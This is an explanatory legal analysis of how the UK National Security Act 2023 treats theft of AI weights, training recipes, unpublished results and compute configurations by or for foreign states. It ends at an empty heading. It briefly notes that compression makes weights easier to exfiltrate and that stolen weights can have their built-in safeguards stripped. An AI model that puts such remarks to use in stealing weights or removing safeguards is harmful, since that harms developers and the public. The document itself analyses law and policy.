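# Theft of AI model weights and research under the UK National Security Act 2023

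## What the Act punishes and what can be stolen from an AI laboratory

The *National Security Act 2023* is the UK's main law against spying, sabotage and covert interference by foreign states. Section 2 created the offence of taking or passing on a trade secret without permission where the conduct is linked to a foreign state. The first example of this offence in the Home Office's *National Security Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* involves artificial intelligence. Person A is one of the few people at a company who know a secret about "sensitive artificial intelligence technology". Person B, who works for a foreign power, asks for it. A's terms of employment forbid disclosure, and A knows that a foreign power is directing B to collect the company's secrets. A hands the secret over, intending to benefit that power. In the Home Office's view, both A and B have committed an offence.

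The example comes from notes that the Home Office wrote to help people read the Act. Parliament has not endorsed them, so they are not law, and there is little or no case law on section 2. The example is also an easy case because it includes the facts a prosecutor would struggle to prove (what A knew, what A intended and who was behind B). It does not describe the "technology", which in a real laboratory could be anything from a file of several terabytes to a ten-second remark.

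### The three espionage offences

Sections 1, 2 and 3 came into force on 20 December 2023. Their elements, taken from the statute, are these:

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Foreign link | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1: protected information | Obtaining, copying, recording, retaining, disclosing or giving access to information under restrictions (or that ought to be) for the UK's safety or interests | Knows, or ought reasonably to know, that the purpose is prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests | Foreign power condition | Life |
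| Section 2: trade secrets | The same acts, done to a trade secret without authority | Knows, or ought reasonably to know, that the conduct is unauthorised | Foreign power condition | 14 years |
| Section 3: assisting a foreign intelligence service | Conduct of any kind | Intends material help to the service's UK-related activities, or knows or ought reasonably to know that such help is likely | The intelligence service itself | 14 years |

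For each offence the court can impose a prison sentence, a fine or both. The foreign power condition is met, roughly, when a person acts for a foreign state or intends to benefit one. In 2026 Parliament added a parallel condition for "designated bodies", organisations that the Home Secretary names because of their part in state threats. According to the Home Office's *National Security (State Threats) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), the new condition works in the same way as the old one.

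Section 2 does not require any harm to the UK. Nor does it require, as section 1 does, a purpose that the defendant knew or should have known was prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests. Once the material counts as a trade secret, the prosecution must still prove that the defendant acted without authority, that they knew or should have known this, and that the conduct was linked to a foreign state. The government explained the difference between the sections in its factsheet *New espionage offences*, updated in June 2025, by pointing to the "inherent wrongness of states seeking to acquire our trade secrets" and to the wider harm to British industry.

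As section 2 is worded, a researcher who gave a training method to a foreign ministry could not defend against the charge by showing that the method had no military use or that Britain lost nothing by it. The section also applies to friendly governments as well as hostile ones. No court has given this reading, which follows from what Parliament left out of the section.

The older law was narrower in this respect. The Act repealed the Official Secrets Acts of 1911, 1920 and 1939, which the Home Office describes as aimed mainly at the threat from early twentieth-century Germany. The central spying offence, in section 1 of the 1911 Act, required a purpose prejudicial to the state. If someone was accused of gathering or passing on information, the material also had to be potentially useful to "an enemy". The maximum sentence was 14 years in prison. The offence would not clearly have covered passing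 a commercial AI secret to a country with which Britain trades freely. The government acknowledged in *New espionage offences* that no earlier offence was designed specifically for the theft of trade secrets by foreign states.

Section 37 requires the consent of the Attorney General, who holds political office as the government's chief legal adviser, before anyone can bring proceedings for these three offences in England and Wales. In Northern Ireland, the Advocate General for Northern Ireland must consent.

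### Model weights

Model weights, training recipes, unpublished results and compute configurations are the materials in an AI laboratory that matter most here. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and together with the code that runs them they make up the working model. They are stored as files on servers, and the laboratory loads them into the memory of specialised chips to answer requests. At two bytes per number, a model with a trillion weights fills about two terabytes, which is hard to send unnoticed over a monitored network but would fit on a portable drive. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports shrinking weights more than sixteenfold with little loss of quality, so size is a weaker barrier to theft than the uncompressed figure suggests.

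The few people who need to handle the weight files directly are mainly the engineers who run the training and serving systems, and sometimes the staff of an outside data centre. Exposure differs between training and serving. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in chip memory, training tends to run on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, while serving users spreads the same unchanging file across rented chips and shared facilities in many places.

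A thief who takes a model's weights gets a finished product that took the developer months of engineering and a very large computing budget to build. A competitor can then run or adapt the model at what *CloakLM* calls "negligible marginal cost". The thief can also remove the model's safeguards, many of which are in the weights themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary could do this and distribute an unrestricted version at scale.

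The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It puts the cost of developing leading closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars and lists nation-states among those who might want to steal them.

Section 2 also covers a person who "provides access to" a trade secret without taking it themselves. In a Home Office example, someone passes access codes for secret clean-energy plans to a person working for a foreign power, who then opens the plans from overseas, and both commit the offence. By the same reasoning, an engineer who lent someone a login to the server holding the weights would be in the same position as one who copied them.

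### Training recipes

A training recipe is the method used to train a model: the mixture of data, the settings, the order and timing of the stages, and the techniques that keep a long training run from failing. The fullest account of how such knowledge leaks is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. The term covers training recipes and much of what falls under the next two headings, but not weights or raw datasets.

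The same recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and in its developers' memories, and each form is open to a different kind of theft. Some insights take a few sentences to convey, while a complete custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong relation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in their workshop thought that an idea as compact as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

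More people hold recipes than hold weights, because engineers and support staff need parts of the recipes to do their jobs. The RAND study gives an invented but plausible example in which a researcher who works on training data asks a colleague how a new recipe depends on the mix of data. The colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues value that recipe at hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing. Nobody in the example is a spy, but sharing like this makes a prosecutor's job harder, because after a few such exchanges it may be difficult to establish who had the recipe or who had permission to have it.

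In some respects, a stolen recipe is worth more than any single set of weights. Stolen weights are one model, which becomes outdated, but a recipe can improve every model its new owner trains afterwards. The new owner needs chips, data and skilled engineers to make much use of it, although a thief without them could sell the recipe to someone who has them. A well-funded state is much more likely than an ordinary criminal to have all of these, or to be the buyer.

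### Unpublished results

Laboratories run many experiments that they never publish. The results are recorded in logs, charts, draft papers and slides for management, and remembered by the people who ran the experiments or attended the presentation. A result can be very short. For example, a scaling law, which is a measured relation between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power, may consist of one formula and a few constants.

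Research results are valuable because they save a rival work, and this includes the results of failed experiments. A rival who learns that an approach does not work need not pay to find out. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this figure excludes the company's earlier research and its ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. Outside analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The gap between the two figures shows that the final run may account for only a small part of a model's cost, though it does not measure the cost of the research, because the hardware was also used for many other things.

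Research results also lose value when another laboratory finds the same thing independently, sometimes within weeks, or when a better method replaces them, though some stay valuable for years. If a theft case reaches trial two years later, everyone in the field may already know the stolen secret.

### Compute configurations

The largest models do not fit on one chip, so a laboratory has to divide the work among thousands. A compute configuration is the way it arranges and tunes the chips, networks and software to do this. It consists mostly of settings files, scripts and specialised code, along with diagrams of the cluster and the experience of the engineers who keep it running. It can be a short list of settings or part of a large codebase.

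Engineers training a model decide how to split its data among the chips. They may have a chip discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which takes more time but frees memory. They may store numbers at lower precision, which speeds up the work but can make training unstable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list published techniques of all these kinds, so the techniques themselves are not secret. A laboratory may, however, keep private the particular combination that works at its own scale, with the settings it found by trial and error.

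A stolen configuration lets the thief get more training from the same hardware, which matters most to a country short of advanced chips. But a configuration is probably harder to reuse than a recipe, because settings tuned to one make of chip and one network may need a lot of rework on another.

### Why foreign states want it

A state that obtains better methods early can make up for some of the chips it lacks. From 2012 to 2023, improved algorithms alone halved the computing power needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance about every eight months, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that a state that obtains a rival's weights could wipe out the rival's technological lead, which may be years long.

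American officials think states are acting on this. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reported that former officials told a House Intelligence Committee hearing that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that had sent millions of requests to American models and used the answers to train their own, a practice called distillation. The agencies wrote that this made development times much shorter and lowered training costs. Two months later the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities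 extracted from American models.

All of this comes from one side of a rivalry, and the two government documents are about copying through queries, not carrying files out of a building. It is still strong evidence of demand, since companies do not send millions of disguised requests for something they do not want, but it is much weaker evidence of the link to a foreign power that section 2 requires. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but a government can be aware of what a company does without having asked for it. A British prosecutor would have to prove that the person acted for a foreign power or intended to benefit one.

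## Which AI material counts as a trade secret

Section 2 protects "any information, document or other article" that passes three tests in subsection (2). First, the material must not be "generally known by, or available to" people with knowledge of or expertise in its field. Second, it must have actual or potential industrial, economic or commercial value that could reasonably be expected to fall if the material became generally known or available to those people. Third, it must be reasonable to expect measures to stop the material spreading, "whether or not it is actually subject to such measures".

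The prosecution has to prove all three conditions for the particular file, method or result that the defendant took. Any answer about AI material has to rest on this wording, the Home Office's notes and inference.

### Weights as information or as an article

Weights probably count as information. The numbers in a file are data, and the Home Office gives "raw data" as an example of information in its comment on section 1, which uses the same phrase as the definition of a trade secret, "information, document or other article". A defendant might argue that weights are not information because nobody can learn a fact by reading a trillion numbers, and because a laboratory uses them more like a machine than like a report.

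A High Court judge has also described weights in these terms. Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty claimed, among other things, that the model was an "article" and an "infringing copy" of its pictures, and that Stability had unlawfully brought it into the UK. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) called the creation of the weights "the process of creation of information" and the stored weights an "intangible record of that information". She was deciding what it means to "make" an article in copyright law, so her remark does not bind a criminal court, but it fits section 2 well.

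If weights are information, a prosecutor does not need to show that they are an "article", but the word still matters for physical things. The Home Office's examples of an "other article" are "a prototype, model, or memory stick", where "model" probably means a physical model, not an AI system. Its notes on section 2 add that a trade secret includes an article from which secret information may be derived. On that view, a stolen drive or an experimental chip could count. A weights file could also count, regardless of the value of the weights themselves, if the laboratory keeps the model's design secret, because an expert can work out the number and size of the model's layers from the file.

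An encrypted copy taken without its key is harder to classify because nobody can yet derive information from it, though the thief may hope to get the key later. Section 2 itself does not mention deriving information from an article, and explanatory notes "usually play a secondary role" in interpretation, according to an earlier judgment that Smith quotes.

*Getty* is also relevant to whether a file can itself be an article. Smith rejected Stability's argument that an article must be physical. She held that the word's meaning depends on its context, which in that case was a 1988 copyright statute that treats electronic storage "in any medium" as copying. Cloud storage came later, but courts generally apply a statute to new technology unless its wording limits it to the technology of its time. A copy held in Amazon's cloud could therefore be an article. Getty still lost on this point because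 Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's photographs and so were not a copy of them.

The meaning of "article" depends on context, so a criminal court could not simply apply this ruling to section 2. Some of the section's wording supports the same answer. It covers copying, recording and providing access, all of which people do to files. It also says that a person "retains" a trade secret by keeping it in their possession "or under their control". Those last words avoid a difficulty that Stability raised in *Getty*, where it cited cases to argue that nobody can possess intangible information. However, section 2 lists "information" separately, so "article" may cover only physical objects, but weights fall within the section on either reading.

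In December 2025 Smith, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), gave Getty permission to appeal against her reading of "infringing copy". She called the point novel and accepted that it could affect AI models and other intangible articles such as software. The law firm Pinsent Masons wrote in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that the case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026. Getty had won on "article", but Smith read the two terms together, so the appeal could change her reading of either. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, wrote in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that her acceptance of intangible articles appeared to depart from EU copyright principles. None of this should affect the word "information" in section 2, which is the main basis for counting weights as trade secrets.

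### What experts already know or can get

The secrecy test depends on whom the court counts as the field. The Home Office's notes refer to people "in circles that normally deal with the information in question". For a training method, that could mean everyone who works in machine learning, or only the much smaller number who train the largest models, and section 2 doesn't specify which. A prosecutor would want the wider group, since most of its members have never worked on a large training run, while the defence would want the narrower one, because a technique familiar to the staff of four or five companies might count as general knowledge among them.

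The phrase "generally known by, or available to" is also slightly ambiguous. The better reading is that "generally" applies to both "known" and "available", so material loses protection only if it is generally known or generally available. The Home Office's paraphrase, "generally known or accessible", supports this reading. A defendant could argue that "generally" applies only to "known", so a secret ends once it is available to any outside expert. But that would remove protection from every secret shared with a contractor, which Parliament is unlikely to have intended.

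The definition uses the present tense, so the court should ask what people in the field knew when the defendant acted. An engineer who copies secret weights for a foreign ministry has copied a trade secret even if somebody publishes the weights a month later. At trial, expert witnesses may have to reconstruct what people in the field knew on a particular day, perhaps two years earlier.

#### Weights that a laboratory has released or lost

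Weights that a developer keeps on its own systems easily pass the secrecy test, even if the developer sells access to the model for years. Users send requests and receive answers, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. Smith found that users of DreamStudio, Stability's online service, never received a copy of the model. Rivals may still use the answers to imitate a model, which is a separate problem.

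Openly released weights are not trade secrets, because they are available to people in the field. Stability put several versions of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and Smith found that people in the UK had downloaded them many times, perhaps millions. Licence terms would not change the result, since people barred from using the weights commercially still have the file. Restricted releases are less clear. Weights sent to any researcher who fills in a form are probably available to the field, but weights given to six partners under confidentiality agreements are not.

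Releasing a model's weights does not disclose its training recipe. Smith described Stable Diffusion's weights as the product of patterns learned in training, and found that they did not store the training images. An outsider with the file can see the model's size and structure but cannot look up the data mixture, the order of the training stages or the developer's abandoned attempts. Anything an expert could work out from the file with ordinary effort is probably "available", and the rest remains secret. The same applies to checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a laboratory saves during training, if it publishes only the final version. An employee who passes on the recipe or the checkpoints of an open model could therefore still commit the offence.

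Whether leaked weights are still a trade secret depends on how widely they have spread. Section 2 applies the same test however the material became available, so a leak can end a secret as completely as a planned release. If someone posts a laboratory's weights on a public file-sharing network and thousands of people copy them, the weights stop being a trade secret. The person who leaked them disclosed a trade secret, but a foreign agent who downloads them the following week does not obtain one. A leak to a single competitor, or a sale on a closed criminal forum, would probably leave the secret intact, since most experts still could not get the file. Cases between these are harder, such as a file that was publicly online for an hour before the laboratory took it down. The court would need evidence of how many people had copied it and whether they passed it on.

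#### Altered copies of public models

Many organisations fine-tune an openly released model, meaning that they train it further on their own data. This produces new weights that outsiders do not have, so they pass the secrecy test even though anyone can download the original. The defence could point out that most of what the defendant took was public. A prosecutor would therefore do better to base the charge on the changes, which some fine-tuning methods store in a small separate file, leaving the original weights unaltered. Whether the changes count as a trade secret then depends mostly on their value. A bank that spent a year fine-tuning a model on its own records has something that a competitor would pay for. A student who spent an afternoon fine-tuning one on a public dataset probably does not, because any expert could produce an equivalent and the student would lose almost nothing if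 it were published.

Compression adds nothing to a model. Anyone who runs the same public tool on the same public model will get much the same compressed file, so a court would probably treat that file as already available. If the compression method is secret, it may be a trade secret, and the file may be an article from which an expert could derive the method.

A compressed copy of a secret model should count as a copy of the secret because it does most of what the original does, even though its weights differ. The person who made it also had to obtain the full weights first, or get somebody else to run the compression, so the prosecution may be able to rely on that earlier act.

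#### Methods that rivals have found or papers have described

Several laboratories can hold the same trade secret. Suppose three of them independently find a way to keep large training runs stable, and none publishes it. On the wide view of the field, the method remains a trade secret in each laboratory, because most of the field still does not know it and cannot get it. On the narrow view, its status becomes doubtful as more of the leading developers discover it, and section 2 does not specify how many must know it before it stops being a trade secret.

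The prosecution has to show that the field did not generally know the method, which would be hard to prove because the companies that could confirm or deny this have good reason not to disclose their own methods. A defence expert might testify that "everyone does this", and the prosecution would need a witness with wide enough experience to contradict it. The same problem affects experimental results. A scaling law that one laboratory measured in private stops being secret when another publishes the same relation, even if the first did not know anyone else was working on it.

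Laboratories also publish papers that describe much of a recipe but leave out the details that make it work. In civil law, under the UK Government's *Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018*, information can be secret "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so an unknown combination of known parts can qualify. The Regulations took these words from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), but section 2 of the National Security Act does not contain them.

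The phrase "any information" is probably wide enough to cover a combination of published techniques. The fact that twelve such techniques work together at a certain scale, in a certain order and with certain settings is itself information, and others in the field may not know it. According to the Home Office's notes, the Act's definition of information in section 34 includes information about techniques and procedures. A defendant could still argue that Parliament knew the civil wording covers combinations and chose not to protect them in this Act, and no court has ruled on the point.

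To be safe, a prosecutor would identify what the papers left out and charge the defendant with taking that. The missing part might be only a page of settings, but those settings could be the most expensive part of the recipe to develop if the laboratory needed hundreds of trial runs to find them. If the papers give every setting that matters and omit only minor details, those details may have too little value to count as a trade secret.

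The same approach applies to compute configurations. Published techniques and the settings a chip manufacturer recommends in its manual are available to others in the field, but the laboratory's own combination usually is not, and neither is specialised code it has kept private.

### Value that publicity would reduce

Part of the material's value has to depend on other people not having it. The threshold is fairly low, because section 2 covers potential value and a fall in value that "could reasonably be expected". The prosecution does not have to prove that the owner lost money or that anyone offered to buy the material.

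The secret weights of a leading model easily qualify as a trade secret. The developer charges people to use the model, and if the weights became public, anyone with enough chips could offer the same service. Weights lose value as newer models overtake them, so those of a model withdrawn three years ago are a weaker case, though they may still have some potential value, for example as a starting point for other work.

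Weights that a laboratory plans to release openly next month are still secret today, but early disclosure can hardly destroy value that the laboratory is about to give away. The prosecution would have to show some value in the delay, such as a commercial launch or a head start for paying customers. Without such value, the weights might fail this test before the release and the secrecy test afterwards.

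An unpublished recipe has value because it saves its holder the cost of working out the method. The recipe would work just as well after publication, but its owner would lose their lead, which is the kind of loss the section describes. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory's unpublished successful results.

Section 2 does not limit trade secrets to successes, but failed experiments take a little more argument because a defendant could say that a method that does not work is worthless. Knowing that a method fails is still valuable because it spares a competitor the attempt, and the laboratory would lose that advantage if the whole field learned of the failure. The evidence of this value will be much stronger for some failures than for others. The complete log of two years of experiments, including several large runs that collapsed, could save a competitor months. One failed test of an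 obvious idea might save it a morning, and a jury could reasonably doubt that this has any value that publicity would reduce.

The Home Office's notes say that potential value could include "an idea in the early stages of development without an immediate ...". An untested proposal for a new training method or a rough sketch of a new chip layout could therefore count. The idea need not be written down, because "information" is not limited to written material.

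However, the note only describes what potential value "could include", so not every idea will have it. Thousands of people in the field read the same papers, and many of them will have the same idea at about the same time, so they may already know an obvious next step in substance. If nobody can explain why an idea might work, its potential value is a guess. The strongest candidates are probably ideas with some early evidence, such as a promising result from a small model that the laboratory intends to try on a large one.

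Compute configurations are the hardest of the four kinds of material to value. A configuration that gets a tenth more work out of a common type of chip would help many competitors, so publishing it would clearly reduce its owner's advantage. A configuration for one laboratory's unusual network may be essential to that laboratory but useless to everyone else. Publishing it would then not reduce its value to the owner, so it could fail the test despite being worth a great deal. The prosecution would reply that a foreign state might build similar hardware, or that an expert could learn general lessons from the settings. An engineer would have to explain to the court why that was realistic.

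### Material that a laboratory would be expected to protect

The test of expected protection depends on what measures it would be reasonable to expect, whatever the laboratory did. Under the Home Office's notes, the information must be "of a kind" that one could reasonably expect to be subject to protective measures. On this view, the court looks at the type of material and how sensible organisations treat it. Evidence that other AI companies protect their weights would help to prove that a careless company's weights are trade secrets.

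Section 2 does not contain the words "of a kind", so a defendant could argue for a narrower test of whether anyone would expect this particular laboratory to protect this particular file. The difference matters for organisations that normally publish everything, including some university groups. Most companies guard their training recipes, so a recipe would meet a test based on the kind of material. But if a laboratory's stated policy is to post each recipe online as soon as it is finished, it would be odd to expect it to keep the next one secret. The wording arguably allows either reading, and English courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

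It is reasonable to expect a commercial laboratory to protect its weights, unpublished recipes and the results of expensive experiments, including failed ones. This is true even if the material circulates widely inside the company, because the relevant measures are those that stop it reaching the rest of the field. An idea mentioned casually is a less certain case, since nobody expects a company to guard every passing remark. One would expect it to protect a proposal it has decided to pursue, but not default settings copied from a manufacturer's guide.

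### What a badly secured laboratory gains

The 2018 Regulations let the owner of a trade secret bring a civil claim for damages or a court order. Their definition of a trade secret, like the one in section 2, requires secrecy and commercial value, but its last requirement is different. The person lawfully in control of the information must have taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. The Intellectual Property Office's *Shh! The importance of keeping your trade secrets, secret* (2021) explains this requirement to businesses in plain language. In *Trade secrets added protection in force* (2018), the law firm HSF Kramer advised companies to limit access to their secrets and to reflect this in their policies, procedures and contracts.

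Suppose a small AI company keeps its weights in a shared folder that all forty employees and several contractors can open. Nobody records downloads, and an engineer copies the file for a foreign ministry. If the company sued under the Regulations, the engineer could argue that it had not done enough to protect the weights, and the court might agree. That argument fails in a prosecution under section 2, because it is reasonable to expect a company to protect such a file, even though this one did not. The Home Office takes a similar view of section 1. It says in its notes that protection continues when reasonable safety standards "have for some reason failed".

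Under section 2, the company's weights can be a trade secret even if it took no measures to protect them. The shared folder would still help the defence on other issues, above all on whether the engineer should have known that copying the file was unauthorised. Poor security can also lead to the weights losing their secrecy. If the company leaves them on a public web page and experts find and copy them, they have become available to the field and no longer pass the secrecy test. A file at an obscure address that no outsider has discovered is a closer case. Anyone could technically reach it, but it is hard to call a file available to experts who do not know it exists.

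A company with poor security may still have a civil claim. Regulation 3 preserves the older claim for breach of confidence, which, as HSF Kramer notes, an owner can bring alongside a claim under the Regulations or instead of one. But poor security can weaken the company's case for a temporary order to stop someone using or disclosing a secret, because regulation 12 requires the court to consider, where appropriate, "the measures taken to protect the trade secret". A prosecution is no substitute for such an order, since its purpose is to punish the defendant and the company does not control it.

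The civil law is also wider because it covers the unlawful *use* of a trade secret as well as its acquisition and disclosure, while section 2 does not list use among its prohibited acts. Civil courts can also make temporary orders against "infringing goods", meaning goods that benefit significantly from an unlawfully taken secret. If a foreign company trains a new model with a stolen recipe, the new weights are probably not the stolen trade secret, much as Smith held that weights trained on Getty's photographs were not copies of them. A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the company obtained, copied or kept the recipe, which it could hardly avoid doing if it used it.

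### Results for each kind of material

No court has applied the definition to AI material, so these conclusions are inferences from the wording of section 2 and the Home Office's notes. They concern only whether something is a trade secret.

| Material | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights kept on the developer's systems | Yes | Outsiders can use the model but cannot get the file; publication would let others offer the same service |
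| Weights released openly | No | The field can download them, whatever the licence |
| Weights leaked widely | No, once copies have spread | Available to the field; the original leaker still disclosed a secret |
| Weights leaked to one rival or a closed forum | Probably | Most experts still cannot get them |
| Fine-tuned copy of a public model | Depends on the changes | The new numbers are secret but may have little value |
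| Public model compressed with a public tool | Probably not | Any expert can make much the same file |
| Unpublished training recipe, including that of an open model | Yes | The weights do not reveal most of it, and it saves a competitor the cost of finding the method |
| Recipe mostly described in papers | Probably, for the undisclosed part | The missing settings or combination may still be secret and valuable |
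| Method that a few rivals also found | Probably | Most of the field does not know it, unless the court defines the field narrowly |
| Unpublished successful results | Yes, until others publish the same finding | They save competitors work |
| Failed experiments | Yes for costly or extensive ones | Competitors could avoid the same failures; a trivial failure may have no such value |
| Early ideas | Sometimes | Potential value is enough, but the idea must not be obvious to the field |
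| Compute configuration tuned by the laboratory | Probably | The combination is private; its value is doubtful if nobody else could use it |
| Standard settings from a manufacturer's guide | No | The field already has them |

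## When AI material is protected information, and the offences that need no secret

Section 1 protects information because of its importance to the country, whether or not it is worth money. Section 1(2) defines "protected information" as material to which someone restricts access "for the purpose of protecting the safety or interests of the United Kingdom", or to which one would reasonably expect someone to restrict access for that purpose. The definition does not depend on whether experts in the field already know the information.

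Section 1 also differs from section 2 in omitting the word "unauthorised". A chief executive who is entitled to share her company's research could therefore commit the section 1 offence by giving it to a foreign state, if the research is protected information and the other elements are present. No court has confirmed this reading, but it follows from the difference in wording.

### Restrictions by a private laboratory

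Anyone can apply the restriction, Jonathan Hall writes in *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* (2025), an annual review that the Act requires. A locked door or a password is enough, and the information needs no government marking. He gives the example of a scientist who restricts access to a process with a military application. A private laboratory's weights or research can therefore be protected information if the laboratory restricts access to them for the purpose set out in the Act.

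The Home Office's notes list password-protected and encrypted information as types of protected information, but the statute requires the password or encryption to be there to protect the UK. Without that requirement, the notes' description would cover nearly every file in a technology company.

A laboratory that guards its training recipe only to stay ahead of competitors probably does not meet this requirement. A prosecutor could argue that the UK's interests include its economy, so a British company that protects its lead also protects those interests. But the company would be acting for its own benefit, and if the prosecutor's argument succeeded, almost every British trade secret would be protected information.

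The prosecutor would do better to rely on the reasonable expectation that access would be restricted, because the laboratory's actual motive then matters much less. Suppose a company discovers that its new model can plan a working attack on the control systems of British power stations, and locks the weights away because it hopes to sell exclusive access to them. A sensible owner would also have locked them away for the country's safety, so the weights are probably still protected information. The defence could object that almost any powerful model might help an attacker, so prosecutors could use this argument to treat an ordinary commercial product as a state secret after the event. That objection is strong for a general-purpose model with no proven dangerous ability, but much weaker for a file of instructions for one particular attack.

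Published safety policies are harder to classify. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would at first give only trusted testers access to the model's most powerful cyber abilities. Such a restriction is meant to prevent misuse, including misuse against people in Britain. Section 1 does not require protecting the UK to be the only purpose, or a company's policy to mention the UK.

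On the other hand, Parliament wrote "the United Kingdom", not "the public". If a general wish to prevent harm were enough, a lock manufacturer that kept its master-key designs secret would hold protected information. A safety policy may be more useful as evidence that one would reasonably expect access to be restricted, since it records the company's own judgement that the material is dangerous. It would also matter whether the company limited who can use a model's ability or who can copy the weights, since it would restrict copying for commercial reasons anyway.

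A request from the UK government makes the case much stronger. If officials ask a laboratory to hold back a model because it could help someone attack Britain, and the laboratory agrees, the restriction has the required purpose. The defence might argue that the laboratory agreed only to please an important customer, but section 1 does not specify whose purpose counts, and the request would make the government's purpose clear. A request from another government is weaker evidence because that government is presumably protecting its own country.

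A laboratory might also exaggerate the danger of its work, perhaps because it sincerely overestimates its own model. According to Hall, section 1 would seem to apply even if a scientist overestimated the importance of what was really just a trade secret. But he expects prosecutions only where there is some objective risk to the UK.

### Government and publicly funded AI

Models built for the armed forces or the intelligence agencies are the clearest case of protected information. The Home Office gives the example of a Ministry of Defence contractor who keeps classified information about a defence system and discloses it to a foreign state. A contractor who kept the weights of a classified targeting model would be in the same position. If the ministry had installed an openly released model, the weights would be unlikely to be protected, since anyone can download them. But the ministry's changes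 to the model, the instructions it gives the model and the fact that it uses the model for a particular task could all be protected.

The AI Security Institute is the part of the UK government that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. An unpublished finding that gives a working method for making a model help with a biological weapon is almost certainly protected information, because the danger is the obvious reason for withholding it. A draft paper held back while staff check the statistics is probably not protected, even if it sits on a password-protected government server. Some findings may stay private for a commercial reason, because a company shared its model in confidence. The prosecution would then have to show that the finding was also dangerous enough that one would expect it to be restricted on security grounds.

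An official who leaks such a finding without any link to a foreign state does not commit the section 1 offence. The Official Secrets Act 1989 may apply instead. Hall gives its maximum sentence as two years.

Training a model on a publicly funded supercomputer does not make it protected information. The computer's passwords are there to keep users out of one another's files and to share out computing time. Public funding for the chips does not make a university group's language model more important to national safety. The stolen material would be protected if the group were working on a defence project, or if the material were about the computer's security, such as a list of its unrepaired faults.

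These results are inferences from the wording of section 1, as no court has applied it to any of this material.

### The withheld cryptographic findings

On 5 December 2026, the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

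Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Any details the NCSC received are protected information because the government restricts them for reasons of national security. If an official passed them to a foreign state, the case would be similar to the Home Office's own examples.

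The companies' copies are less certain to be protected information. Anthropic and OpenAI said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, which suggests that they want to protect internet users everywhere. They did not mention the UK. A defendant could therefore argue that the companies restricted the findings to benefit the world in general, or the United States.

That argument does not address what one would reasonably expect. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the threat would remain "the domain of national security" and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. A prosecutor could use this to show that any responsible person holding the findings would keep them from foreign states, partly for the UK's sake. The defence could point out that Whitehouse also said there was no immediate threat, and that newer encryption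 already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. But section 1 does not require an immediate threat, and about 30% of traffic still lacks that protection. The companies' copies are probably protected information on this basis.

If so, the offence could apply widely. Section 1 covers conduct anywhere in the world and, unlike section 2, does not require a UK person to hold the material. A thief who copied the findings in California for a third country could commit the offence. So could a mathematician who found the same weakness independently and gave it to a foreign intelligence agency, because the definition does not depend on who discovered the information. In both cases the prosecution would still have to prove a purpose prejudicial to the UK.

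Anthropic has treated other findings differently, publishing *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* in July 2026. The paper described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, so it would have been hard to argue, even before publication, that anyone should restrict the results to protect the UK.

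The weights of the unreleased models that found the withheld weaknesses might also be protected. The companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards to stop those models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If a foreign state could use stolen weights to find the same weaknesses, much of the argument for protecting the findings also applies to the weights. These models are probably the best current example of commercial models whose weights section 1 might cover.

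### A purpose prejudicial to the UK

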